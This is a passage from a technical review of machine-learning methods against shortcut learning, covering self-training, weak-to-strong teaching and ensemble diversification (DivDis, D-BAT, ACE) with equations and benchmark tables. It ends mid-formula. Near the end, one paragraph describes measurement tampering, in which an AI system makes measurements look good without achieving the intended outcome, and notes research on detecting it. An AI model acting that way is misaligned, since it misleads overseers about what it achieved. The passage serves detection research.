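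Confidence is also a poor guide for choosing between training runs. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO on blurred ImageNet images with five random seeds. The final entropies were nearly identical, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy. Combining the predictions of several adapted versions of the network improved accuracy by roughly one to four points in tests without a planted shortcut.

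Better pretraining can give self-training a better starting point. In *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) combined self-training with contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. Across eight datasets whose labelled and unlabelled data came from different distributions, the combination was 3–8% more accurate than either method alone. In a simplified theoretical model, the combination could succeed where each method alone failed. The two methods did not reinforce each other when the labelled and unlabelled data came from the same distribution.

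### Very few unlabelled images

Self-training also needs enough suitable unlabelled data. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* reports an extreme test in which the labelled data omit one combination of class and spurious feature, and the unlabelled data contain only that combination. The unlabelled set then has 56 images for Waterbirds, 1,387 for CelebA and 2,998 for coloured digits.

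| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| ATDOC (pseudo-labels) | 47.3% | 31.8% | 3.1% |
| STAR (pseudo-labels) | 49.8% | 24.4% | 2.2% |
| The paper's robust method | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |

The paper's method also uses pseudo-labels, but it builds them from ten simple classifiers, each fitted to a random sample of the labelled data. For each unlabelled image, it mixes the ten classifiers' predicted probabilities. The final classifier then trains on whichever mixtures and small changes to the image's features raise its loss most, so it depends less on the mistakes of any one of the ten.

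The test images in this comparison all belong to one class, so a classifier that always gave that label would score 100%. The high scores on Waterbirds and CelebA therefore do not show how well the method separates the two classes. All the methods also used a few labelled target images to choose their settings. Without these images, the robust method scored 83.3%, 76.0% and 4.9%.

The setting is also very different from the one Chen and colleagues analysed, where the shortcut is assumed to be unrelated to the label in the unlabelled data. Here the shortcut always indicates the wrong label. On the coloured digits, the starting classifier was wrong on about 99% of the target images, so later training had almost no correct pseudo-labels to learn from.

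### A weaker model that teaches a stronger one

In one-way labelling, the student can be a more capable model than its teacher. When such a student becomes more accurate than the teacher that labelled its data, this is called weak-to-strong generalisation. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses how shortcuts affect it.

The minority share η is the fraction of examples that contradict the shortcut, or one minus the spurious ratio. The teacher trains on labelled data with minority share η<sub>ℓ</sub> and then labels a separate set with share η<sub>u</sub>. The student trains only on these pseudo-labels. Both models are evaluated on a test set with share η<sub>t</sub>, and the gain is the teacher's error minus the student's.

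Liu and colleagues derive the gain for linear regression on pretrained features. Both models can represent the true rule, so errors come from limited, noisy labels. The formula is simplest when the teacher and student represent the background in completely different ways and there are plenty of unlabelled examples. The gain is then proportional to

*k* + *M*[(η<sub>t</sub> − η<sub>ℓ</sub>)² − (η<sub>u</sub> − η<sub>ℓ</sub>)²],

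where *k* is the number of dimensions in which the teacher represents the background, and *M* measures how clearly its features separate typical from untypical backgrounds.

The gain shrinks with the square of the difference between the labelled and unlabelled minority shares. Suppose 5% of the labelled examples contradict the shortcut and the test set is balanced. The gain is *k* + 0.2025*M* if the unlabelled set also has a 5% minority share, but only *k* if the unlabelled set is balanced. The student can also do worse than its teacher. With η<sub>ℓ</sub> = 0.4, η<sub>u</sub> = 0.1 and a balanced test set, the gain is *k* − 0.08*M*, which is negative when *M* exceeds 12.5*k*.

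More exceptions in the unlabelled data can make the student worse. A student that cannot reproduce the teacher's background-dependent errors learns the average of the teacher's predictions over the unlabelled mixture, and that average is most reliable when the mixture matches the teacher's training mixture. A fixed teacher keeps making the same mistakes on the exceptions, whereas in self-training the pseudo-labels can improve as the network changes.

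If the teacher and student represent the background similarly, the student can copy more of the teacher's errors and usually gains less. Dissimilar models therefore help in one-way labelling, where only the teacher labels data for the student, as well as in co-training.

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on Waterbirds and three other image datasets, using ten pairs drawn from five pretrained networks. They kept each network's features fixed and trained only a final classifier. When the labelled and unlabelled data both had the labelled data's original imbalance, the average gain was positive on all four datasets. It fell as the unlabelled data became more balanced. When the labelled data were balanced, the gain instead rose as the unlabelled data became more balanced.

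### Retraining on confident examples

To recover some of the lost gain, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the unlabelled examples about which it is most confident, using the teacher's pseudo-labels. They also replace the usual loss, −log *p*, with

(1 − *p<sup>q</sup>*)/*q*,

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the pseudo-label and *q* is between 0 and 1. This limits the penalty when the student strongly disagrees with the teacher. At *p* = 0.01, for example, the usual loss is 4.6, but the new loss with *q* = 0.5 is 1.8. A wrong pseudo-label therefore has less influence on the student.

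Experiments tested this method when only the labelled data or only the unlabelled data were balanced. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons with ordinary weak-to-strong training. The improvements are mean relative improvements, so a 10% improvement on an accuracy of 60% would give 66%.

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ (age, with gender as shortcut) | 4.3% | 3.8% |
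| BG-COCO (cat or dog, with indoor or outdoor scene) | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet-9 (objects, with background) | 11.7% | no defined worst group |

All three failures involved MAE, one of the pretrained networks, with imbalanced labelled data and balanced unlabelled data. In this setting, selecting confident examples mattered more than changing the loss. On Waterbirds, retraining on all the examples rather than only the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points, while going back to the usual loss lowered it by 2.4.

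The selection appears to work here partly by removing many of the exceptions, where the teacher's labels are least reliable. This makes the unlabelled data more like the teacher's training data. Removing the exceptions limits the damage from a poor teacher, but it also discards much of the evidence against the shortcut. A teacher that labels the exceptions correctly would therefore be a better remedy where one exists.

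### Evidence from language models

No one appears to have published a test of co-training or weak-to-strong teaching in which a language model or reward model (a model that scores answers for use in training) is trained on data with a known shortcut. The available experiments each cover part of this question.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports weak-to-strong training on 15 language tasks without planted shortcuts. The teachers had 1–3 billion parameters and the students 7–9 billion. Across 12 teacher-student pairs, the students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% after training on the teachers' labels. The teachers averaged 79.2%, and students trained on true labels averaged 86.3%.

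Students gained more on tasks where their errors differed more from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student. The negative correlation fits Liu and colleagues' theory, but it does not show that dissimilarity caused the gains. The researchers also found that, among 130 language models, more capable models make more similar mistakes, so a usefully different teacher could be harder to find.

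A second experiment included shortcuts but no weak-to-strong training. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They added a distracting feature to one solution in each pair at random, so it was unrelated to correctness. The model had to identify the correct solution without labels for these problems. In one method, the model labelled examples itself, and later prompts included those labels as a guide. Other methods searched for a direction in the model's internal activations that separates true from false statements.

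Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the feature was a statement that a character agreed with the solution. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the feature was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a changed verb tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the model represents agreement more prominently than the other two features.

They found a similar problem with political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. Only ensembles built from many directions in the model's activations avoided this, and ensembles did not help reliably on the other tests. In Chen and colleagues' theory, self-training can remove a shortcut unrelated to the label, but only if the starting classifier already relies mainly on the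 right feature. The methods here had no labels from the task itself to ensure that.

Self-training can also fail without a shortcut in the data. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes language models that answer a mathematics problem several times, treat the most common answer as correct and train to produce it. In one such run, the model's reward for matching these pseudo-labels climbed quickly, but their accuracy rose briefly and then fell to zero. Labels from a separate, slowly updated copy of the model kept getting more accurate, but accuracy stayed at about 25% when that copy was never updated.

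*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a similar collapse, in which accuracy on held-out problems dropped suddenly as the model's outputs diverged sharply from those of the original model. Training on only the easiest problems prevented the collapse for three passes through the data. But the model soon agreed with its own pseudo-labels about 90% of the time, so it may have avoided collapse mainly because it had little left to learn from them.

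### What to try first

Self-training from a well-pretrained network takes the least compute of the options, and it is a sensible first attempt if the unlabelled data contain many exceptions to the shortcut. Chen and colleagues' results support renewing the pseudo-labels often, with little training between rounds. In their CelebA experiment, they also kept training on the labelled images.

Before self-training starts, labelling a small sample of images that contradict the suspected shortcut and sorting them by the network's confidence can help predict whether it will work. If accuracy rises with confidence, self-training has a reasonable chance of helping. If the most confident predictions are the least accurate, self-training is likely to make the network rely more on the shortcut. A small sample can reveal only large differences in accuracy. With 100 such images, the most confident quarter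 contains 25, and its measured accuracy has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points.

The same images can show whether training is going wrong. Falling accuracy on them is a reason to stop, even if average accuracy is steady and the network is growing more confident. Researchers who don't know the shortcut can't pick out these images, but they can shuffle image patches as a partial check that needs no labels. Confident predictions that stay the same after shuffling probably depend on background, colour or texture.

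When one of these signs appears, switching to a different teacher is more promising than running more rounds with the same one. A network that cannot detect the shortcut, such as a shape network when the shortcut is colour, can label the data for a standard network. Co-training is worth the extra effort mainly when the second network correctly classifies many images that this teacher gets wrong, as seems to have happened on CelebA.

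## Training networks to disagree on unlabelled data

Self-training and co-training both need a model that already resists the shortcut to some degree. Without one, diversification can produce several candidate models that disagree on unlabelled images, and someone then chooses between them.

Two methods from February 2022 established the approach. Lee and colleagues introduced DivDis, which trains all its models together and pushes their predictions towards statistical independence. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues) introduced D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), which trains one model after another and penalises each for agreeing with the earlier ones.

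### Heads with independent predictions

A DivDis network has several output heads, usually two, on top of shared layers. Every training step uses a batch of labelled images and a batch of unlabelled ones, and adjusts the whole network to lower

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *C<sub>i</sub>* + λ<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> *I<sub>ij</sub>* + λ<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *R<sub>i</sub>*.

*C<sub>i</sub>* is the cross-entropy of head *i* on the labelled images, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the head assigns to the correct label. *I<sub>ij</sub>* is the mutual information between the predictions of heads *i* and *j* on the unlabelled images. *R<sub>i</sub>* is a penalty on implausible class proportions. The weights λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> set the importance of the last two terms.

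Let *P<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) be the average probability that head *i* gives to label *a* over the unlabelled batch. Let *P<sub>ij</sub>*(*a*, *b*) be the average, over the same images, of head *i*'s probability for label *a* times head *j*'s probability for label *b*. Then

*I<sub>ij</sub>* = Σ<sub>*a*,*b*</sub> *P<sub>ij</sub>*(*a*, *b*) log [*P<sub>ij</sub>*(*a*, *b*) / (*P<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) *P<sub>j</sub>*(*b*))].

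This is zero when one head's answer gives no help in predicting the other's. The penalty on class proportions is

*R<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *P<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) log [*P<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*)],

where *Q*(*a*) is the share of images expected to have label *a*, usually taken from the labelled data.

One step takes about twice as much time and memory as an ordinary training step, because the network processes two batches. Extra heads add little to either, since they share almost all the layers.

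### Why DivDis does not simply reward disagreement

The table compares four possible partners for a head that classifies by the animal, using a hypothetical unlabelled set with equal numbers of cows on grass, camels on sand, cows on sand and camels on grass. *Q* is set to half cows and half camels, and logarithms are to base 2, so the units are bits.

| Rule of the other head | Kinds of image on which the heads agree | Mutual information | Class penalty |
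|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 4 of 4 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Background | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite of the animal rule | 0 of 4 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Always "cow" | 2 of 4 | 0 | 1 bit |

The animal head and the background head give each of the four combinations of answers on a quarter of the images. Each head answers "cow" half the time, so every ratio inside the logarithm is (1/4)/(1/2 × 1/2) = 1, and the mutual information is zero. With the opposite head, only two combinations occur, each on half the images. The ratio for each is then 2, so the mutual information is log 2, or one bit, the maximum for two labels.

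A loss that rewarded only disagreement would be lowest for a second head that always contradicts the first on unlabelled images. Lee and colleagues point out that this opposite head uses exactly the same features as the first, so it adds no new hypothesis. It would also have to label an unlabelled cow on grass "camel" while correctly labelling the cows on grass in the labelled set. A large network can do this if something irrelevant, such as image quality, distinguishes the two sets.

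Mutual information also discourages heads that mix the two rules, at least on balanced data. Suppose both heads classify cows on grass and camels on sand correctly. Let the probability of "cow" for a cow on sand be *a* from one head and *b* from the other, and for a camel on grass 1 − *a* and 1 − *b*. The average probability that both answer "cow" is

(1 + *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))/4.

Independence requires this to be 1/4, so *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) must be zero. This happens only if one of *a* and *b* is 1 and the other is 0, so one head uses the animal and the other uses the background. If both heads instead give each class a probability of 1/2 on every unfamiliar combination, their mutual information is about 0.19 bits.

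The class penalty rules out a head that always predicts "cow", which would otherwise satisfy the independence term. The expected class proportions don't need to be accurate. On the original Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed close to 80% even when Lee and colleagues set the expected share of one class to 0.1.

In a simple experiment with DivDis, the labelled points lay in two opposite quadrants of a square and the unlabelled points lay in all four. Either a horizontal or a vertical line could separate the labelled classes perfectly. For about the first 100 steps, both heads learned to fit the labels and became more alike. They then diverged, one towards the horizontal line and the other towards the vertical. The same happened when noise made the true rule slightly less accurate on the labelled data than the spurious one, so DivDis can find a rule that ordinary training would miss.

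### DivDis when the shortcut predicts every label

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, on four versions of CelebA-CC with different pairs of facial attributes, and on MultiNLI-CC. They used the original validation sets as unlabelled data. In MultiNLI-CC, a language task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model can take a shortcut because contradictions often contain words such as "never" or "nobody".

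They compared DivDis with ordinary training and two methods that give some labelled examples more weight. JTT ("Just Train Twice") trains a second model with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, gives more weight to the group with the highest loss. All figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Task and shortcut | Ordinary training | Better of JTT and Group DRO | DivDis |
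|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC: bird type, background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA-CC: open mouth, lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA-CC: attractive, smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA-CC: wavy hair, high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA-CC: heavy make-up, big lips | 23.0% | 49.3% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI-CC: contradiction, negative words | 22.8% | 40.5% | 71.5% |

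DivDis did best on five of the six tasks, but on the wavy hair task it did worse than ordinary training. The comparison with JTT and Group DRO favours DivDis, because those two methods give more weight to labelled exceptions to the spurious correlation, which these datasets lack, and neither method uses unlabelled images.

A pair of independently trained networks is a fairer comparison on Waterbirds-CC. Their worst-group accuracy was 34.8%, and using a few extra labels to choose between them barely raised it. Such labels therefore account for very little of DivDis's 82.4% worst-group accuracy. The class penalty accounts for some of it, since DivDis reached 77.5% without that term.

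When the digit and photograph were completely correlated in the labelled MNIST-CIFAR pairs, DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy, while ordinary training, JTT and Group DRO stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing. The other methods caught up as Lee and colleagues added labelled exceptions to the correlation. Maps of the image areas that influenced each head showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph.

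### DivDis on less artificial data

Camelyon17 is a larger and more realistic test of DivDis, with no planted shortcut. DivDis detected tumours at an unseen hospital with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for NoisyStudent, a self-training method, and 67.7% for plain pseudo-labelling. DivDis can therefore help with differences between hospitals that no one has identified, though the result doesn't show which features the chosen head stopped using.

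The gain was much smaller on chest X-rays, where a classifier can use a chest drain as a shortcut for identifying a collapsed lung. Lee and colleagues measured the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. For diseased patients without a drain, ordinary training had an AUC of 0.717, pseudo-labelling 0.721 and DivDis 0.737. For patients with a drain, all three were between 0.902 and 0.904. Lee and colleagues had sampled the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which requires knowing which images show one.

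On the original Waterbirds and CelebA datasets, whose labelled data include some exceptions to the spurious correlation, worst-group accuracy depended on the information available for tuning each method.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
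| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

DivDis did much worse than JTT on CelebA when both could use worst-group accuracy for tuning. JTT can give extra weight to the blond men in the labelled set, whereas DivDis treats them like any other examples. JTT is the better choice if the labelled data contain enough exceptions like these and the validation set has group labels. DivDis did better when only average accuracy was available for tuning.

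### D-BAT: one network after another

D-BAT starts with an ordinary network, which will probably use the shortcut. It then trains a second network with separate weights to fit the labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled images. For two labels, 0 and 1, the penalty for agreeing on an unlabelled image *x* is

*A*(*x*) = −log [*p*<sub>1</sub>(0) *p*<sub>2</sub>(1) + *p*<sub>1</sub>(1) *p*<sub>2</sub>(0)],

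where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities that the two networks give to each label. If each network drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities, the expression in brackets would be the chance that the answers differed.

Suppose the first network is 99% confident that a camel on grass is a cow. The penalty is 3.92 if the second network is also 99% confident in "cow", 0.69 if it gives both classes equal probability, and 0.02 if it is 99% confident in "camel". The penalty therefore pushes the second network towards a confident opposite answer.

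With the first network fixed, the second minimises

(1/*N*) [Σ *L*(*x*, *y*) + α Σ *A*(*x*)].

The first sum runs over the labelled images, and *L* is the usual classification loss for image *x* with label *y*. The second sum runs over the unlabelled images, *N* scales the total, and α sets the weight of disagreement. For each network after the second, the penalty is averaged over all earlier networks. When a task has more than two classes, the method treats one network's predicted class as one label and groups all other classes into a second label.

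Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both networks at once, but this was unstable and tended to produce more complicated rules. Training them in sequence keeps the simplest rule as one of the candidates, which is useful because that rule is sometimes the right one.

A worst-case argument justifies maximal disagreement. If at least one rule is best on both the labelled data and the new data, the first network's error on the new data cannot exceed its largest disagreement there with any rule that fits the labels. In the balanced cow and camel set, rules that fit the labels and treat images of the same kind alike can differ from the background rule on at most half the images, which is exactly the background rule's error rate.

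Unlike the error bounds for co-training, this bound does not assume independent views. But it depends on the largest disagreement over all possible rules, and training finds only one of them. A flexible network that can tell labelled and unlabelled images apart could also disagree on every unlabelled image, in which case the bound would put no useful limit on the error.

### A theorem for two features

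Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds a second feature in a simplified setting. Each example has two binary features, which can represent an animal and its background. In the labelled data, both features always match the label. The first network uses only the background, and the two features conflict in the unlabelled examples used in the proof.

For a cow on sand, the first network predicts "camel" with probability 1. The penalty then reduces to −log *p*<sub>2</sub>(cow), which is lowest when the second network predicts "cow" with probability 1. Likewise, the second network must predict "camel" for a camel on grass to minimise the penalty. The labelled data train it to classify cows on grass and camels on sand correctly, so its predictions match the animal in all four cases.

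The theorem identifies the rule that minimises the loss but does not show that training will find it. It also covers only four possible inputs, so the network has no other way to disagree. With real photographs, the network might disagree by using image quality or some other detail. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that poorly chosen unlabelled data can add another shortcut in this way, because recognising the unlabelled images may be easier than learning a different feature.

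The theorem also assumes that the first network uses a single feature. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, by Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), argues that this assumption often fails when two features are about equally simple. The first network then tends to use a mixture of both, and a second network trained to disagree with it does not necessarily learn either feature on its own.

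### What D-BAT achieved

In the main experiments, Pagliardini and colleagues trained two networks and chose the one with the higher validation accuracy. In the first three tasks below, the shortcut predicts every label in the labelled data and is random in the test data. The Waterbirds figures are average accuracies on the original version of the dataset.

| Task | Ordinary network | Better D-BAT network |
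|---|---|---|
| Ten digits, each with its own colour | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Coat or dress, below a digit | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| Car or truck, below a digit | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| Office-Home (65 kinds of object) | 50.4% | 51.1% |

The large gains are on Camelyon17 and on tasks in which the shortcut predicts every label. On Office-Home, where the training images are clip art and product photographs and the test images are photographs of objects in real settings, the difference is within the margin of error. A change in image style does not necessarily create a choice between two clear rules, and without that choice, making networks disagree helps little.

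D-BAT's 93.1% on Camelyon17 is not directly comparable with DivDis's 90.4%, because D-BAT used unlabelled images from the test hospital. With unlabelled images from the validation hospital, which DivDis also used, D-BAT reached 88.8%. The two methods therefore performed about equally well on this dataset.

The best value of α ranged from 1 for small networks to 0.000001 for a ResNet-50 on Camelyon17, so a user has to search a wide range. Pagliardini and colleagues explain that large networks can more easily disagree without using different features. A small α is also safer when the first network already classifies most of the unlabelled images correctly, since a large α would force the second network to make mistakes.

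Disagreement between networks can also help to detect unfamiliar images. The researchers trained ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes, encouraged the D-BAT networks to disagree on the other five, and then tested the ensembles on images from CIFAR-100. The ordinary ensemble was often more than 90% confident in its answers, while the D-BAT ensemble's confidence was mostly below 70%. Accuracy on the five familiar classes was similar, at 91.2% for D-BAT and 92.0% for the ordinary ensemble. Disagreement can therefore mark images that a person should check, even when nobody can yet choose the right network.

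### A dispute over how to measure disagreement

Pagliardini and colleagues criticise mutual information because it has to be estimated from many images together, whereas D-BAT's penalty is a sum over single images and works with small batches. They also argue that mutual information can be misleading, because it is at its maximum when two networks make opposite predictions on every unlabelled image, even if they use entirely different features.

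They demonstrate the second problem on a version of the four-quadrant DivDis experiment. They draw unlabelled points only from the two quadrants without labels, where the horizontal and vertical rules always give opposite answers. DivDis then avoids this pair of rules, which is the correct one. Lee and colleagues had used points from all four quadrants, where the two rules are independent and DivDis finds them.

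D-BAT has the reverse problem in the cow and camel example. On the balanced set, the animal and background networks agree on half the images, so D-BAT penalises even the correct pair. Both criticisms are valid for the data they assume. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues confirmed in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) that each loss works best with a different mixture of unlabelled images.

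### Separating gradients instead of predictions

An earlier method, from *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) by Teney, Abbasnejad and others, makes networks differ by comparing their gradients instead of their predictions. These gradients measure how much a small change in each part of the input would change a network's output. For a photograph of a cow, a network that classifies by the animal should have large gradients on the cow, and one that classifies by the background should have large gradients on the background.

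For each pair of classifiers and each training image, the method penalises

∇*g*<sub>1</sub>(*h*) · ∇*g*<sub>2</sub>(*h*),

where *h* is the image or the features that a fixed encoder extracts from it, *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> are the classifiers' scores for their predicted classes, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to *h*. The product is zero when the two classifiers respond to separate parts of *h*, and large and positive when both respond to the same parts in the same way.

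The main advantage of using gradients is that the labelled images are enough. DivDis and D-BAT can separate two rules only if the rules disagree on some unlabelled images. Gradients can separate them even on an image of a cow on grass, where both rules predict "cow".

However, different gradients do not guarantee different features. As with co-training on the two halves of a photograph, both networks could classify by background, one from the left side and one from the right, and the product of their gradients would still be zero. Pagliardini and colleagues say this kind of redundancy probably explains the method's poor results in their own test, where training two classifiers this way either reduced accuracy or taught them very little about the more complex feature.

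Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on collages of four small images, each of which predicts the label. The images are a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR photograph. They tested how well the best model in each set could classify by each image alone. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the last row gives their reported upper bound.

| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
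|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient method, 8 networks | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Gradient method, 16 networks | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Four DivDis heads roughly matched 16 separate networks trained with the gradient method, using about one-fifteenth as many parameters. Neither method learned much from the photograph, the hardest of the four images in each collage. The gradient method did better than DivDis on these collages when its developers used up to 96 networks.

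Doubling the width and height of the collages hurt the gradient method much more than DivDis. With 16 networks, the gradient method's accuracy on house numbers fell from 86.3% to 49.6% in Lee and colleagues' implementation, while DivDis with four heads still reached 73.0%. The drop may have occurred because a larger image gives networks more ways to respond to separate pixels while using the same feature. The gradient method also failed when its networks shared their early layers.

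On Waterbirds-CC, two networks trained with the gradient method had a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, no better than an ordinary ensemble. DivDis had an advantage in this comparison because it also used unlabelled images. The DivDis and D-BAT papers report these comparisons, often with far fewer networks than the gradient method was designed for. The results show that the gradient method is computationally demanding and sensitive to image size, but they are weaker evidence about how well it can work with many networks.

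Shamsi and colleagues have since applied both kinds of diversity to networks that adapt to unlabelled test images. They keep several copies of a network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal features, and train each copy to be more confident on the new images. A penalty keeps the copies' predictions, weights or gradients apart. In their experiments, separating the gradients stabilised the adaptation most. This differs from the collage results, but here all the copies start from one trained network and share most of its weights, and most of the tests use corrupted images rather than a shortcut that predicts every label.

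### Disagreeing on only some images

ACE, which Daniels and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the most direct successor to DivDis and D-BAT. Two rules usually agree on part of the unlabelled data, so ACE trains the heads to disagree only on the images where they already differ most. The user supplies a lower limit on the share of unlabelled images that contradict the shortcut.

Suppose a batch has 200 unlabelled images and the limit is 10%. ACE multiplies head 1's probability for "cow" by head 2's probability for "camel" and selects the ten images with the highest products. It trains head 1 to answer "cow" and head 2 to answer "camel" on these ten. It then repeats this with the labels reversed for another ten images. The other 180 images do not affect this part of the loss.

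If *T* is the first set of *k* selected images, its contribution to the loss is

(1/*k*) Σ<sub>*x* in *T*</sub> [−log *p*<sub>1</sub>(cow) − log *p*<sub>2</sub>(camel)].

These are pseudo-labels, as in co-training, except that the two heads receive opposite ones. The limit starts at zero and rises steadily to the chosen value during training, so the heads first exaggerate their clearest differences. ACE therefore relies on small initial differences between the heads to point towards a useful second rule.

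If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, they can reach a loss of zero as long as the batch contains at least ten images of each selected kind. Unlike D-BAT, ACE does not penalise the heads for agreeing on the remaining images. It also requires confident predictions, whereas DivDis has no separate term to prevent undecided ones. Daniels and colleagues report that DivDis therefore had relatively poor accuracy on realistic datasets when they measured how well its heads captured both rules.

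The researchers tested ACE on six image and language datasets with complete correlation, including Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and a two-label version of MultiNLI. ACE matched or beat DivDis and D-BAT when its limit suited the unlabelled data, but it performed poorly when the limit exceeded the true share of contradicting examples. The scores average accuracy on the true and spurious rules, and the researchers used test labels to match each head to a rule. The scores therefore measure how well ACE separates the rules, not how accurate a head would be if someone chose it with limited information.

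Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes measurements look good without achieving the outcome they are meant to indicate. A detector trained on trusted examples may learn to check only whether the measurements look good. ACE was competitive with existing methods without using the untrusted measurements that those methods rely on. This is an early sign that diversification can help outside image classification.

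*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) tries to remove the need for a separate unlabelled set by encouraging networks to disagree on hard examples found in the labelled training data. The paper reports better accuracy on several altered or unusual versions of ImageNet, a much larger dataset than those used for DivDis and D-BAT. But if a shortcut predicts every training label, it also predicts the labels of the hard examples, so disagreement on them would not show which network follows the shortcut.

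*DIVERSE*, from 2026, avoids retraining as well. It adds small layers that rescale a trained network's features, then uses an evolutionary search to find settings for these layers that keep the network's accuracy but change its predictions. On handwritten digits, chest X-rays and CIFAR-10, the search found several accurate variants that behaved differently. This would be a quick way to produce hypotheses, but different predictions don't prove that the variants use different features, and rescaling may not recover a feature that the original network never learned.

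## Choosing unlabelled data that contradicts the shortcut

DivDis and D-BAT both compare predictions on unlabelled images, so their results depend on how often those images contradict the shortcut. The spurious ratio, *r*, is the share of examples in a dataset on which the shortcut gives the true label, such as photographs of cows on grass or camels on sand. A lower *r* means that more of the examples contradict the shortcut.

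A labelled set with complete correlation has *r* = 1. If the background carries no information about the animal, a balanced set with two classes has *r* = 0.5. At *r* = 0, the background always points to the wrong animal. With more classes, the uninformative value is lower. When Pagliardini and colleagues coloured ten kinds of digit at random, the colour matched the digit about one time in ten, so *r* was about 0.1.

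### What the ratio does to each loss

Suppose one network classifies by the animal and the other by the background, the two classes are equally common, and *r* is the same for both. The networks agree exactly when the background is right, so they agree on a share *r* of the photographs. Their mutual information in bits is

1 + *r* log<sub>2</sub> *r* + (1 − *r*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *r*).

The last column of the table gives D-BAT's average penalty for this pair when both networks are 99% confident in every answer.

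| *r* | Photographs on which the rules agree | Mutual information | D-BAT penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 bit | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.19 bits | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 1.97 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 0.19 bits | 2.95 |

Training lowers these quantities, so D-BAT's loss favours the correct pair most at *r* = 0 and DivDis's loss favours it most at *r* = 0.5. The two sides disagreed about mutual information because each tested at the ratio that suits its own loss. At *r* = 1 the two rules give the same answer on every photograph, so comparing predictions cannot separate them.

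At other ratios, the lowest loss can belong to a wrong rule. Take DivDis first, and suppose one head uses the background while the other fits the labels. The second head then agrees with the first on all the typical photographs, a share *r* of the total. To be independent, the heads must agree on half of all photographs, so they must also agree on a share

(0.5 − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

of the exceptions. Each of these agreements is a mistake by the second head, because the background is wrong on every exception. The second head therefore misclassifies half of the exceptions at *r* = 0, a third at *r* = 0.25 and none at *r* = 0.5. Above 0.5, heads that fit the labels agree too often to be independent, and the closest they can come is to disagree on every exception, as the correct pair does. The loss still points towards the right rule there, although fewer exceptions remain to learn from.

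D-BAT has a different problem, because it also penalises agreement on the typical photographs. An unlabelled cow on grass looks like the labelled ones, so the second network cannot disagree about it without fitting the labels less well. Suppose the first network is certain of its answers and the second cannot tell the two sets apart. Let *p* be the probability that the second network gives to the right answer on a typical photograph. The part of the loss that depends on *p* is

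−log *p* − α*r* log(1 − *p*),

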